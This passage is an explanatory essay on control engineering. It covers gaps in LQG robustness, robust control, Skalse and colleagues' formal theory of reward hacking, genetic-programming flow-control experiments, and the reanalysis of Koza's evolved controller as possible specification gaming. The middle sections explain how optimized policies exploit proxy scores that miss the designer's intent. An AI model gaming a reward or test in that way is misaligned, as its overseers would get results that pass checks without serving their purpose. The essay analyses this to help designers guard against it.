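Such gaps probably don't arise just because black-box search tries formulas without knowing why they work. A result from 1978 is strong evidence that an engineer with a correct model and a proper calculation could also have ended up with an unsound controller.

If the plant's equations are linear and J is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the command, a formula directly gives the best law, called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). When the sensors measure the whole state, the LQR tolerates large errors in the model. According to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997), P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that the plant stays stable if its actuators respond at least half as strongly as the model assumes, with no upper limit. This guarantee requires positive weights and no products of state and command in J, according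 to the MIT lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*. The LQR has this safety margin even though J has no term for tolerance of errors.

Sensors seldom measure the whole state, so engineers usually estimate it with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, feeds it the same commands and keeps correcting it toward the sensor readings. The regulator then uses the copy's state in place of the plant's. Engineers call this combination LQG, where the G stands for the Gaussian noise that the calculation assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the combination has no guaranteed safety margins.

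The proof is a small example:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + noise

The sensor reads x₁ with some noise of its own. The command is u, and m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer believes to be 1. J is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the weight on performance. The optimal law multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter multiplies its corrections by d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is now the assumed strength of the noise in the plant. If the actuator's true strength is m, the controlled plant can be stable only if

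1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

Both d and f are greater than 4, so an actuator 1/16 (about 6 percent) stronger than assumed is enough to make the plant unstable, whatever the weights. When q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, and an error of 1 percent is enough.

The margin shrinks as the product d·f grows. The filter's copy assumes m = 1, so if the actuator is stronger, the copy mispredicts the effect of every command. The filter's corrections amplify this error by a factor of d, and the regulator's response amplifies it by a factor of f. Raising q reduces the relative penalty on actuation, which increases f and shrinks the margin. Doyle observes that control engineers had often treated reducing this penalty as a way to make a design less sensitive to errors. The calculation of J assumes m = 1, so a law that fails at m = 1.01 gets the same J as it would if it still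 worked at m = 2.

This example is unusually harsh because the same disturbance enters both equations. If it entered only through the actuator, a designer could recover nearly all of the LQR margin by assuming very strong noise. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design. The problem also arose in practical applications. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

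An exact calculation can therefore miss something vital, just as a blind search can, because J leaves it out. The two methods still differ in risk. A search on real hardware tests each law with the actuator's true strength, so a law that fails at that strength gets a bad score. A law that scores well may still be close to instability and fail when a valve wears or the weather changes. LQG designers can use their model to compute stability margins before they build anything, while engineers who evolve a law without a model can only run more tests.

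### How robust control responded

Control theorists responded by including model error in the problem. The designer specifies a set of plants close to the model and looks for a control law that works on all of them. One basic tool is the small-gain theorem, for which the designer treats the unknown part of the plant as a separate box in a loop with everything known. If signals shrink on every trip around the loop, the system is stable whatever the box contains, as long as its effect stays within the assumed size.

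According to Safonov and Fan, George Zames introduced H-infinity control in 1981. LQG minimizes an average cost, whereas H-infinity control minimizes the largest amplification at any frequency, so the controller is designed for the worst case. In 1982 Doyle added the structured singular value, which accounts for which parts of the plant are uncertain, so the designer need not allow for errors that cannot occur.

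Loop transfer recovery, an earlier repair for LQG, deliberately exaggerates the noise in the calculation to make the controller less sensitive. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* notes that this worsens the original quadratic cost, J. It must, because the LQG law already minimized J, so any change that adds robustness will make J worse.

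Robust designs can also have gaps. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal*, give examples of H-infinity and related controllers that tolerate errors in the plant but become unstable after vanishingly small changes to the controller's own coefficients, which the designers had assumed were exact. Even very detailed models miss "unknown unknowns", according to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota (2019). Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, a blog post for a graduate course on feedback and learning, says that simply minimizing cost produces "cheap, fragile garbage". Recht advises writing everything that matters into the cost, the constraints or the solution method, and still expecting years of simulation and pilot programs.

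### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of when a proxy can lead a designer astray. They work in reinforcement learning, so they call a control law a policy, π, and they maximize a reward instead of minimizing a cost. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

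J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. Laws A and B from the invented example fit this definition. If the engineer's true weight is 0.5 and the search uses 1.5, the proxy prefers A and the engineer would prefer B. A wrong weight is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if J contains all the right terms.

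The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. It creates some ties and breaks others, but neither counts as a reversal. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy causes a reversal, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

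Such safe proxies do not exist when the set of policies is rich enough. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the set to contain an open set, meaning that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction while the policy stays in the set. Any two unhackable reward functions must then rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy on such a set therefore cannot be simpler than the true reward without sometimes conflicting with it.

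The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each count is multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore rises in a fixed direction in the space of visit counts, like a slope on a map. If the proxy rises to the north and the true reward rises to the northeast, a step to the west-northwest raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. No such step exists if both rise in the same direction, but then they rank all policies alike. An open set always has room for such a step. This is also true among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, so discarding the poor performers does not help.

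The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Flow experiments violate the first assumption, and many of their cost functions violate the second. The Lille cost, for example, squares the average time the valves are open, so it is not a sum of rewards for individual moments.

Whether a proxy can be hacked also depends on the set of laws being searched. A search over lists of instructions, with a cap on length and a fixed stock of constants, covers a finite set, even if it contains trillions of laws. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues give a more hopeful theorem, that a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are enough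 to show why the condition is needed. If one ranks higher under the true reward, a proxy can rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, reverse them, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. The corrected theorem establishes only that an unhackable proxy exists. The designer may have written down a different one, and a single reversed pair among trillions of laws is enough to make it hackable.

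The definition is therefore very strict, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, since it counts reversals that make almost no difference and reversals between policies that no search would ever reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls it particularly strict, and one of its proofs applies the definition to only two policies, the best one under the proxy and a fixed reference policy. That comparison is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is whether optimizing the proxy made things worse.

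A hackable proxy does not have to lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. To prevent hacking, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the set of policies, limiting how hard the search optimizes, or using a method that does not maximize a reward. Engineers who use genetic programming already cap the length of their formulas and stop after a few generations, mainly to save laboratory time. Both habits may also give some protection against a bad proxy.

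## Flow experiments in which the search found a mechanism nobody had planned

An imperfect cost function can still produce a control law the designer is glad to have. In a few flow studies, the law also worked in a way the designer had not expected.

### Calming one oscillator by shaking another

The two simulated oscillators are the easiest place to see how a search can reach such a law, because a little algebra explains the result. Duriez and colleagues wrote the plant as

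da₁/dt = σ₁a₁ + a₂
da₂/dt = −a₁ + σ₁a₂
da₃/dt = −0.1a₃ + 10a₄
da₄/dt = −10a₃ − 0.1a₄ + b

where σ₁ = 0.1 − (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²) and the command b must stay between −1 and 1. Without the squared terms, b has no route to a₁ or a₂, which is why linear theory classes the unstable oscillator as uncontrollable.

Let E₁ = a₁² + a₂² be the energy of the unstable oscillator and E₂ = a₃² + a₄² the energy of the stable one. Multiplying each equation by twice its own variable and adding them in pairs gives

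dE₁/dt = 2(0.1 − E₁ − E₂)E₁
dE₂/dt = −0.2E₂ + 2a₄b

Without control, E₂ dies away and E₁ settles at 0.1. If b keeps E₂ above 0.1, the bracket in the first equation stays negative and E₁ shrinks toward zero.

To raise E₂, the command must have the same sign as a₄, much as a parent pushes a swing in the direction it is already moving. The law b = k × a₄ does this. Over a cycle a₄² averages half of E₂, so E₂ grows at a rate of k − 0.2, which is positive for any k above 0.2. The law needs no clock or frequency value because a₄ supplies the timing. A constant command fails because even at full strength it holds E₂ at only about 0.01.

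This gives the search an easy first step. J is about 0.1 with no control, while pushing at full strength all the time adds at most 0.01 to J. A formula as short as b = a₄ would therefore cut J roughly tenfold, and later generations could reduce the control effort.

The evolved law has this form. Duriez and colleagues split it into 5.475 × a₄, which provides the push, and a long second factor, which depends mainly on E₁ and sets the strength of the push. When E₁ exceeds about 10⁻¹⁰, the law drives the stable oscillator until σ₁ reaches about −5. At that rate, the swings of the unstable oscillator shrink about 150-fold per unit of time. The push then fades, and the swings slowly start to grow again. The team knew this mechanism in advance, so the run tested only whether the search could find it, whereas in the laboratory experiments nobody knew the answer beforehand.

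### A slow jet behind a step

Water that flows over a downward step separates from the wall and leaves a region behind the step where some of the water flows backward. In *Closed-loop separation control using machine learning* (2014), Gautier, Aider and colleagues tried to shrink this region with a jet. According to Gautier's doctoral thesis, a controller based on a linear model had worked on the step, but they turned to genetic programming because faster flows behave nonlinearly and are hard to model well.

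The step was 1.5 centimeters high, in a channel 15 centimeters wide, and the water moved at 7.3 centimeters per second. A slot upstream of the edge could blow water into the stream or suck it out. A laser lit a vertical sheet along the middle of the channel, a camera filmed small particles drifting through it, and a computer turned the images into 42 velocity maps per second. The sensor reading s was the area of backward flow, divided by its average without control. The cost was

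J = (mean of s) + 1.5 × (mean of |b|)²

where b is the jet speed as a fraction of its maximum, with suction counted as negative. The same reading s was both the law's only input and the main part of its score.

Most of the random laws in the first generation just held the jet at its limit, and the team gave any law that did this a very poor score without testing it. Each of the others ran for one minute, and refilling the jet's tank could take up to two minutes more. The team got through about 1,000 laws a day, so 12 generations of 500 laws took about six days. Every 250 laws, they measured the uncontrolled flow again to correct for drift in temperature and flow rate. All the laws in the first generation did worse than no control at all. A few good ones appeared in the second, and the best scores leveled off after the eighth.

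The winning formula is complicated, but it has one input and one output, so its graph is easy to read. When s is near 1, the jet blows hard and the region quickly shrinks. After that, s mostly stays between 0.12 and 0.32, where the jet blows harder as the region grows. Below 0.12, the jet switches to suction. The jet therefore alternates between a long spell of blowing and a short spell of suction, repeating the cycle about every ten seconds.

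The standard way to shrink the region of slow water behind the step is to pulse the jet about ten times faster than the evolved law does. The layer between the slow water and the fast outer stream rolls up into vortices about once a second, through the Kelvin–Helmholtz instability, and the standard method pulses the jet at that rate. The team tested it with a 1-hertz timer that kept the jet on for half of each cycle. The timer scored 0.423, and the evolved law, acting at about 0.1 hertz, scored 0.419. That is a tie, since the preprint gives no error bars and a difference of 1 percent is small for one-minute trials of an unsteady flow. The timer may also have had room to improve, because the preprint reports no search over the share of the cycle in which the jet is on.

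A frequency of 0.1 hertz is close to that of flapping, a slower motion in which the whole region swells and shrinks. Gautier and colleagues think the law ended up at this frequency because s measures the whole region and J rewards moments of weak blowing. The ingredients of the formulas probably mattered too. They included s, constants and ordinary functions but no clock, so a law could act at 1 hertz only if s itself varied at 1 hertz. This made the standard solution hard to reach, which the designers probably didn't intend.

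The region shrank by 80 percent, as Gautier, Aider and colleagues (2015) report in both the preprint and the abstract of the published article. Duriez and colleagues give 58 percent for the same experiment, but they probably reported the fall in J, from 1 to 0.42, as the fall in area.

The team also ran both laws, unchanged, at two other flow speeds. They give the speeds as Reynolds numbers, which are proportional to speed when the step and the water stay the same.

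| Flow speed (Reynolds number) | J, evolved law | J, 1-hertz timer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 cm/s (900) | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 7.3 cm/s (1,350) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 cm/s (1,800) | 0.49 | 0.98 |

These costs come from the preprint. The table in Duriez and colleagues instead lists 0.33 and 0.59 for the evolved law at the lower and higher speeds, and 0.75 and 0.76 for the timer. But their text reports reductions of more than 50 percent for the evolved law and less than 10 percent for the timer, which fits the preprint's numbers and contradicts their table. The published abstract says only that the evolved law did better than the timer when the Reynolds number varied by a factor of two, which is consistent with both sets of numbers.

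The timer fails because the vortices form at a different rate when the water changes speed. An engineer who knew the new speed could reset the timer, and controllers that make this adjustment already exist. The experiment did not include one, so the table shows the value of having some feedback more than the value of this particular law. Still, the law's robustness was an unplanned benefit, since J did not include it and the search ran at a single speed.

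The step experiment fits the test for an unanticipated mechanism well. The control law reduced the backward flow, and its slow action surprised the team. They also had reason to want slow action, because vortices on a full-size car form a few hundred times a second, too fast for many actuators. A law that works at a tenth of that rate could use slower hardware.

The evidence that flapping is the cause is weaker, since it rests mainly on two similar frequencies. Running the same slow pattern of blowing and suction on a timer would test the idea, as would a steady jet of the same average strength (about 0.38, with s at 0.20 and J at 0.419). The preprint reports neither test.

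### Fast pulses on the Orléans ramp

The team on the Orléans ramp could explain more about how their laws worked, because after the search they mapped the air flow with cameras that were not used in the scoring. *Closed-loop separation control over a sharp edge ramp using Genetic Programming* describes three searches with different weights on effort and examines eight of the resulting laws. The actuators were 54 pairs of small jets just upstream of the ramp's edge, with valves that could only open or close. The benchmark was a timer set to 30 hertz, close to the roughly 27 hertz at which large vortices leave the ramp.

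| Law | Length of separated flow (ramp heights) | Time open | Jet speed (m/s) | Momentum coefficient (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5.40 | – | – | – |
| 30-hertz timer | 3.14 | 50% | 62.3 | 16.5 |
| Law 7 | 3.16 | 49% | 57.3 | 13.7 |
| Law 1 | 3.31 | 25% | 62.6 | 8.4 |

The momentum coefficient measures how much momentum the jets add, relative to the stream. The study concentrates on law 7, which produced the 17 percent saving in momentum that Duriez and colleagues reported. Its valves were open for almost exactly as long as the timer's, so nearly all of the saving came from slower jets. The study notes that valves switching at very high rates do not open fully, which slows the jets. If that happened here, the saving came more from the valves' slow response than from the law's timing. Fast switching may not be the full explanation, since a law that pulsed at only about 24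 hertz also had slow jets. J did not register a saving, because the effort term for law 7 during the search was 0.40, slightly above the timer's 0.38.

Law 1, from the search with the heaviest weight on effort, makes a better trade-off. With jets at full speed, it used about half the timer's momentum and left a separated region only 5 percent longer. The study compares all eight laws with the same timer, which is open half the time. A timer open a quarter of the time would have been the natural comparison for Law 1.

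The timer and law 7 shorten the separated region by nearly the same amount but in different ways, and the evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the saving. The timer locks on to the natural vortices and produces large ones, which sweep outer air toward the wall. Law 7 pulses mostly above 130 hertz, although according to the study its frequency measurements above 100 hertz are rough. The velocity maps show smaller vortices under law 7 and a mixing layer that thickens about one and a half times as fast.

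The formula for law 7 suggests where the fast pulses come from:

b = −1.23 × (0.59 + s₁ + s₂ + tanh(s₂)) / (s₂ × s₅) + ln((s₅ + s₃) / (s₄ + s₅))

The valves open when b is positive. The input s₅ is the difference between one friction sensor's reading and its average over ten readings, and the controller updated about 1,000 times a second. Such a difference changes sign very often, and the first term, usually the larger one, changes sign with it. By supplying s₅ as an input, the team had probably made fast switching easy to find without planning to use it.

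Duriez and colleagues were surprised that the frequencies did not match the timer's. The search had found fast pulsing, which was already known in the field but which nobody had planned to use on this ramp. The ramp study cites earlier work on separated flows in which the best frequencies differed by a factor of more than ten.

### Two known tricks in one law

Cornejo Maceda, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *Apprentissage automatique de lois de contrôle d’écoulement par programmation génétique*, used the fluidic pinball, the simulated stream that flows past three spinning cylinders. Their J was the power lost to drag plus the power spent on spinning the cylinders. After ten generations of 100 laws, the search produced a law short enough to print in full:

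front cylinder: b₁ = −s(t)
bottom cylinder: b₂ = 1.76 − s(t) × s(t − 1)
top cylinder: b₃ = −1.80

Here s(t) is the vertical speed of the flow at a point five diameters behind the rear cylinders, and s(t − 1) is the same reading one time unit earlier. The two rear cylinders spin in opposite directions at nearly constant speed and draw the flow inward behind them. Engineers call this boat-tailing because it has the effect of a tapered stern. The front cylinder turns back and forth in response to the swinging wake. This is a form of phasor control, in which a controller feeds an oscillation back with a suitable delay. The search also picked the measuring point from 15 candidates, and that choice sets the delay because a disturbance takes time to travel downstream.

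Both mechanisms were already in the literature, and the team had chosen the pinball partly because it can reproduce six known ways of calming a wake, but they had not planned to combine the two. The combination lowered J by 46.0 percent, compared with 42.7 percent for the best steady boat-tailing, which a scan of spin speeds had found at about 1.8. The search arrived at almost the same speed for the rear cylinders, so most of the improvement comes from the mechanism the team already had. Adding the front cylinder's feedback made J about 6 percent lower than with the best steady boat-tailing. The scan could not have found the combination, because it varied only the rear cylinders' speed and kept the front cylinder still.

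In a later pinball study, *Stabilization of the fluidic pinball with gradient-enriched machine learning control*, the aim was a perfectly symmetric, steady flow, but the best laws spun the cylinders asymmetrically, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that asymmetric forcing may be typical when a symmetric body has a flow that leans to one side, as the uncontrolled pinball's does. A simpler optimizer, which chose three constant spin speeds, also settled on asymmetric forcing once the team stopped requiring symmetry, so the discovery did not depend on genetic programming.

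Cornejo Maceda, Varon and colleagues (2022) tested the enriched method in the laboratory in *Stabilization of a multi-frequency open cavity flow with gradient-enriched machine learning control*. The flow over an open cavity oscillates at several frequencies, and the learned feedback cut its fluctuations to 1 percent of their original level. More recent work has often used simulators, including the HyGO toolbox of 2025 and *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. In the coding-agent study, the agent may rewrite the controller as a feedback law, a delayed filter or a scheduler, but it cannot change the simulator or the reward.

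### Why these surprises were welcome

In the step and ramp experiments, laws were scored in the physical flow, so they could not benefit from errors in a simulator, and a law that needed stronger jets than the hardware had would have scored badly. A misleading score could therefore come mainly from the sensors. On the step, the camera saw only one vertical sheet in the middle of the channel, so a law could also have lowered J by moving the backward flow toward the side walls. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the experiment had no second measurement to rule it out.

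The ramp team had found a similar weakness in their sensors. As the separated region shrinks, the friction at a sensor inside it first rises, then falls once the end of the region gets close to the sensor. A very good law could therefore have looked mediocre, so the team added pressure readings to J. The velocity maps later confirmed the shorter separation.

Weak actuators also helped keep the surprises fairly safe. The jet on the step could blow or suck only up to a fixed speed and at no more than about 2 hertz, so it could do little that was drastic. A weak jet can change a large flow only by nudging a motion that the flow then amplifies, and the surprise on the step and the ramp was which motion the control laws nudged. In the Lorenz system without a penalty, by contrast, the command could grow large enough to change the scale of the whole system.

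The penalty on effort discouraged brute force in all of these studies. On the pinball it needed no arbitrary weight, because drag and spinning both consume power and the team could add the two directly. It is hard to say how much each condition contributed, because although the ramp study varied the weight on effort, nobody repeated a search with a stronger actuator or replaced the real flow with a flawed simulator to see whether the unplanned results would become undesirable.

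The intended result was also narrower than the engineering goal. Gautier and colleagues measured the area of backward flow but not drag. That area matters for vehicles because of its link to drag, which they call "far from trivial". The ramp team tested at a single wind speed and did not report how long valves last when they switch more than 100 times a second. The step result comes from one search, so another run might have produced a different mechanism.

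Not every search produces a surprise. In the experiment with two mixing streams of air, for example, the evolved law pulsed at about the same average rate as the best timer. Researchers have more reason to publish a law that works in a new way than one that repeats a known method or scores well without doing what was intended, so published cases are a poor guide to how often an unplanned mechanism is welcome.

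## Evolved programs that met the score and missed the intent

Some evolved controllers score well, but an experienced engineer would not install them. In one well-documented case, Koza, Keane and colleagues (1999) reported in *Automatic creation of both the topology and parameters for a robust controller* that genetic programming had designed a controller more than twice as effective as one from a textbook. Five years later Andrea Soltoggio, then a student in Norway, rebuilt the controller and traced its advantage to limits that the score did not include.

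### A plant with two lags

The plant responds to its command through two delays in a row, as when a boiler warms the water in a radiator and the radiator then warms the room. Engineers write it as

K/(τs + 1)²

where s stands for "the rate of change of". Written out in full, the output y and the command u obey

τ² d²y/dt² + 2τ dy/dt + y = Ku

K sets how far the output finally moves for each volt of command, and τ sets how slowly each stage responds. The controller has to raise the output from 0 to 1 volt quickly, with less than 2 percent overshoot, for any K between 1 and 2 and any τ between 0.5 and 1 second. Holding the output at 1 volt takes a command of at most 1 volt, but getting there quickly takes a much larger command at the start. The achievable speed therefore depends heavily on how large a command the controller is allowed to give.

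The textbook *Modern Control Systems*, by Richard Dorf and Robert Bishop, solves the problem with a PID controller and a pre-filter. The pre-filter smooths the reference signal, which is the value the output should reach.

Koza's group ran a search that could connect standard parts, including amplifiers, integrators, differentiators and lags, in any arrangement. It was larger than the searches in the flow experiments, with 66,000 candidates per generation, each tested in a circuit simulator.

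### The ten tests behind the score

The patent *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis controllers*, by Koza, Keane and colleagues, describes a cost function J that adds up the results of ten simulated tests.

| Tests | What the simulator did | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stepped the reference signal up to 1 volt or 1 microvolt, with K at 1 or 2 and τ at 0.5 or 1 | Time-weighted error |
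| 1 | Sent a 10-nanosecond spike through the reference signal | Up to 0.06 if the output jumped too far |
| 1 | Swept the reference signal through 121 frequencies, from 0.01 to 10,000 hertz | About 0.15 for each frequency that came through too strongly |

The time-weighted error in the first eight tests is

∫ t · |e(t)| · A · B dt, from t = 0 to t = 9.6 seconds

where e(t) is the gap between the output and the reference signal. Multiplying by t makes an error cost more the longer it lasts. A is normally 1 but rises to 10 when the output overshoots by more than 2 percent. B scales up the errors in the microvolt tests so that they count as much as the others. The group included the tiny steps because they limited the command to between −40 and +40 volts, and a controller behaves differently when it runs into that limit.

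This cost function is careful by the standards of the field. It tests four versions of the plant and penalizes overshoot. The group said the last test was meant to keep extreme high frequencies out of the command, since these can damage delicate parts of a plant.

The search ran once. According to a later version of the patent, *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis of controllers*, 60 percent of the first random candidates could not be simulated and received a J of 100 million. The best of the others scored 8.26. After 33 generations and 44.5 hours on 66 processors, the winner scored 0.1639, with no penalty from the spike or the frequency sweep. A single bad frequency would have nearly doubled that score, so the sweep heavily penalized the faults it measured.

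The winning controller had the textbook controller's proportional, integral and derivative terms, plus a second-derivative term. Its time-weighted error, averaged over the eight step tests, was 2.42 times smaller than the textbook controller's. Its rise time was 71 percent of the textbook controller's and its settling time 32 percent, and it suppressed disturbances 8.97 times better. Koza and colleagues had given similar but rounder figures in 1999.

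### What the second derivative does

*A Comparison of Genetic Programming and Genetic Algorithms* (Soltoggio, 2004) reproduced the evolved controller in different software. The first problem was the second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change is changing.

Sensor signals always carry some fast ripple. At a high frequency ω, each lag in the plant shrinks the ripple by a factor of about τω, so the two lags together shrink it by about (τω)². Taking a first derivative enlarges the ripple by a factor of ω. The plant's smoothing still outweighs this, so faster ripples reach the output more weakly. Taking a second derivative enlarges the ripple by ω², which cancels the ω² in the plant's smoothing, so ripples of any frequency reach the output at about the same strength. Engineers call this infinite bandwidth from the feedback signal to the output.

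In theory, infinite bandwidth lets the controller react to any disturbance at once, but Soltoggio points out that it is "not applicable to real systems". The actuator would have to follow all the sensor noise, however fast. The group also had not limited how quickly the command could change, so J did not penalize such rapid changes.

The frequency sweep did not reveal this because it varied the reference signal, which the controller smooths with a pre-filter. Sensor noise enters with the plant's measured output and bypasses the pre-filter. The evolved and textbook controllers both had a bandwidth of about 1 hertz when measured from the reference signal. Soltoggio found that the evolved controller's bandwidth, measured from the feedback signal, was about 50 times that of the textbook controller, even after a filter was added to make it finite.

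Nobody can build a perfect first derivative either, and engineers routinely add a similar filter to PID controllers, which makes "could not be built as specified" a less serious criticism than it sounds. The filtered version still outperformed the textbook controller in Soltoggio's simulations, so the infinite bandwidth alone does not explain the improvement.

### An ordinary controller with the same freedom

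Soltoggio then gave the textbook controller the same freedom. The textbook method uses a single setting, also written ω, to determine how hard the controller pushes. Dorf and Bishop had chosen 8, which kept the command well within its limit. Soltoggio doubled it to 16, capped the integral term at 8 volts and added a gain of 3 on the feedback signal. The table gives the results for K = 1 and τ = 0.5.

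| | Textbook PID | Evolved controller | Retuned PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted error (mV·s²) | 49.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Rise time (ms) | 391 | 239 | 210 |
| Settling time (ms) | 629 | 417 | 326 |
| Overshoot | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Deviation under a disturbance (mV) | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Largest command (V) | 8.6 | 19.4 | 36.0 |
| Fastest change of command (V/s) | 460 | 1,927 | 8,761 |
| Bandwidth from feedback signal (rad/s) | 57.6 | 3,070 | 435 |

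The first two columns agree fairly well with the original claims. The evolved controller's time-weighted error is about 2.5 times smaller than the textbook controller's, and it suppresses the disturbance about nine times better. The settling time improves by less than in the patent, though the patent's figure is an average over eight tests and this table covers one plant.

In the third column, an ordinary PID controller, roughly tuned by hand, beat the evolved one on speed, error and disturbance rejection, which undermines the conclusion people drew from the first two columns. The PID controller had no second derivative and needed only a seventh of the bandwidth. In a shorter workshop paper, *A Case Study of GP and GAs*, Soltoggio concludes that the evolved controller "does not beat the text book controller as claimed".

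Speed alone accounts for most of the retuned controller's improvement. If a response keeps its shape but runs F times faster, its time-weighted error falls by a factor of F². Doubling the speed of the textbook response should therefore cut the error from 49.0 to about 12.3, close to the measured 13.5. By the same rule, the evolved controller appears to behave much like the textbook one sped up by a factor of about 1.6, which also fits its rise time. Both improvements seem to come from stronger control action, which Dorf and Bishop could have achieved by increasing one setting.

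The retuned PID controller shows that beating the textbook controller did not require a new structure, but its comparison with the evolved controller is not perfectly even. Its largest command was nearly twice the evolved controller's, and its command changed four and a half times as fast. Soltoggio did not tune a PID controller to the evolved controller's peak of 19.4 volts, so the second derivative might still help at equal control effort.

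Soltoggio's account is also inconsistent about the 40-volt limit. It mentions the limit but later describes saturation (running at the limit) as something the group had not specified. The patent shows that the limit existed. Soltoggio probably meant that J contained nothing to discourage a controller from hitting it. Both the evolved and the retuned controllers hit it on the slowest, weakest version of the plant (K = 1, τ = 1). According to Soltoggio, most industrial users would object to that because it works the actuator so hard.

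### A second search with better limits

Soltoggio then used a genetic algorithm to tune 11 numbers in a fixed PID structure. This time the command could change by no more than 10,000 volts per second, and J penalized spiky or oscillating commands.

The winning controller switched the command between its limits of −40 and +40 volts as fast as the rules allowed, a style that engineers call bang-bang control. On the plant with K = 2 and τ = 0.5, it cut the time-weighted error to 2.8, against 19.9 for the controller of Koza's group. A stated limit thus became an operating point, much as the unstated ones had. Theory would predict this for this plant, since the fastest way to move something with limited force is usually to push as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible.

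Soltoggio's own J also failed to penalize sensitivity to sensor noise at first, because the initial runs contained none. The search effectively switched off the controller's two noise filters by moving them to frequencies where they had no effect. When Soltoggio then added noise, the command swung so violently that it could have damaged the plant or worn out the actuator. After about 30 more generations with noise in the tests, the search had turned the filters back on. The derivative filter's cutoff fell from 1,614 to 90 radians per second, and the feedback gain from 3.2 to 0.95.

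The first runs had also left out disturbances. The resulting controller let a disturbance move the output by 2.6 to 2.8 millivolts, several times the 0.64 millivolts in the evolved controller's column above, although the plant settings differ. Soltoggio knew what had gone wrong in the earlier work, but a noise-free test still produced a controller that could not tolerate noise.

### Gaming or an incomplete brief?

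Koza's group knew about sensor noise, which the patent mentions as something a designer might add to J. In *Automatic Synthesis of Both the Topology and Tuning* (2000), Keane, Yu and Koza evolved a controller for two other families of plants, using a J built from 48 simulations. Six of these fed noise into the sensor, and another six measured how close the system was to instability. They note that suppressing sensor noise often conflicts directly with responding quickly. The earlier J had left out this conflict. The new tests still measured the noise at the plant's output, so a controller that shook its actuator could pass as long as the plant smoothed out the shaking.

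That work predates Soltoggio's analysis and so does not answer it. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010), published after the analysis, still lists the second-derivative controller among 76 achievements and links it to a patent that Harry Jones received in 1942 for a controller of this type. Under Koza's criteria, matching a once-patented invention is enough to qualify, so the entry could stand even if the controller had performed worse than the textbook one. The patent also means that second derivatives were not new to control engineers, and that at least one person had thought them useful.

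Whether the case counts as specification gaming depends on whose intent matters. Koza's group welcomed the second derivative and credited it in their patent with improving the score. Soltoggio would have rejected it, and says most industrial engineers would too.

The missing rate limit seems better described as an incomplete brief than as gaming. The group asked for speed, set one limit on the command and got a controller that was fast within that limit. A contractor given the same brief could have delivered the same thing in good faith. The frequency sweep is closer to gaming, because the group had written down its purpose, to protect the plant from extreme high frequencies, and the winning controller passed the test without serving that purpose. The search kept whatever lowered J, and nothing in it was designed to exploit the gap between the test and its purpose. The sweep happened to check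 only one of two signal paths.

In either case the remedy is to add the missing test and run the search again. The comparison was the more misleading part of the episode, because the evolved controller could use 40 volts while the textbook controller was set to use less than a quarter of that. The group credited the difference in results to the search. The ramp experiment in Lille had a similar flaw, since its benchmark had been chosen without the penalty that J later applied to it. Neither mistake requires evolution, and Doyle's LQG example had already shown that an exact calculation can omit a safety margin in the same way.

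The case weakens one selling point of the method. Koza's group stressed that the user need not supply the controller's structure or the settings of its parts, but Soltoggio replies that a lack of control theory "favors the production of inapplicable controllers", because an experienced engineer would have spotted the missing limits at once.

### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures have long shared stories about results that met the literal request but not its intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 of these stories from the people involved. Several concern programs or controllers, and they differ in where the gap between score and intent lay.

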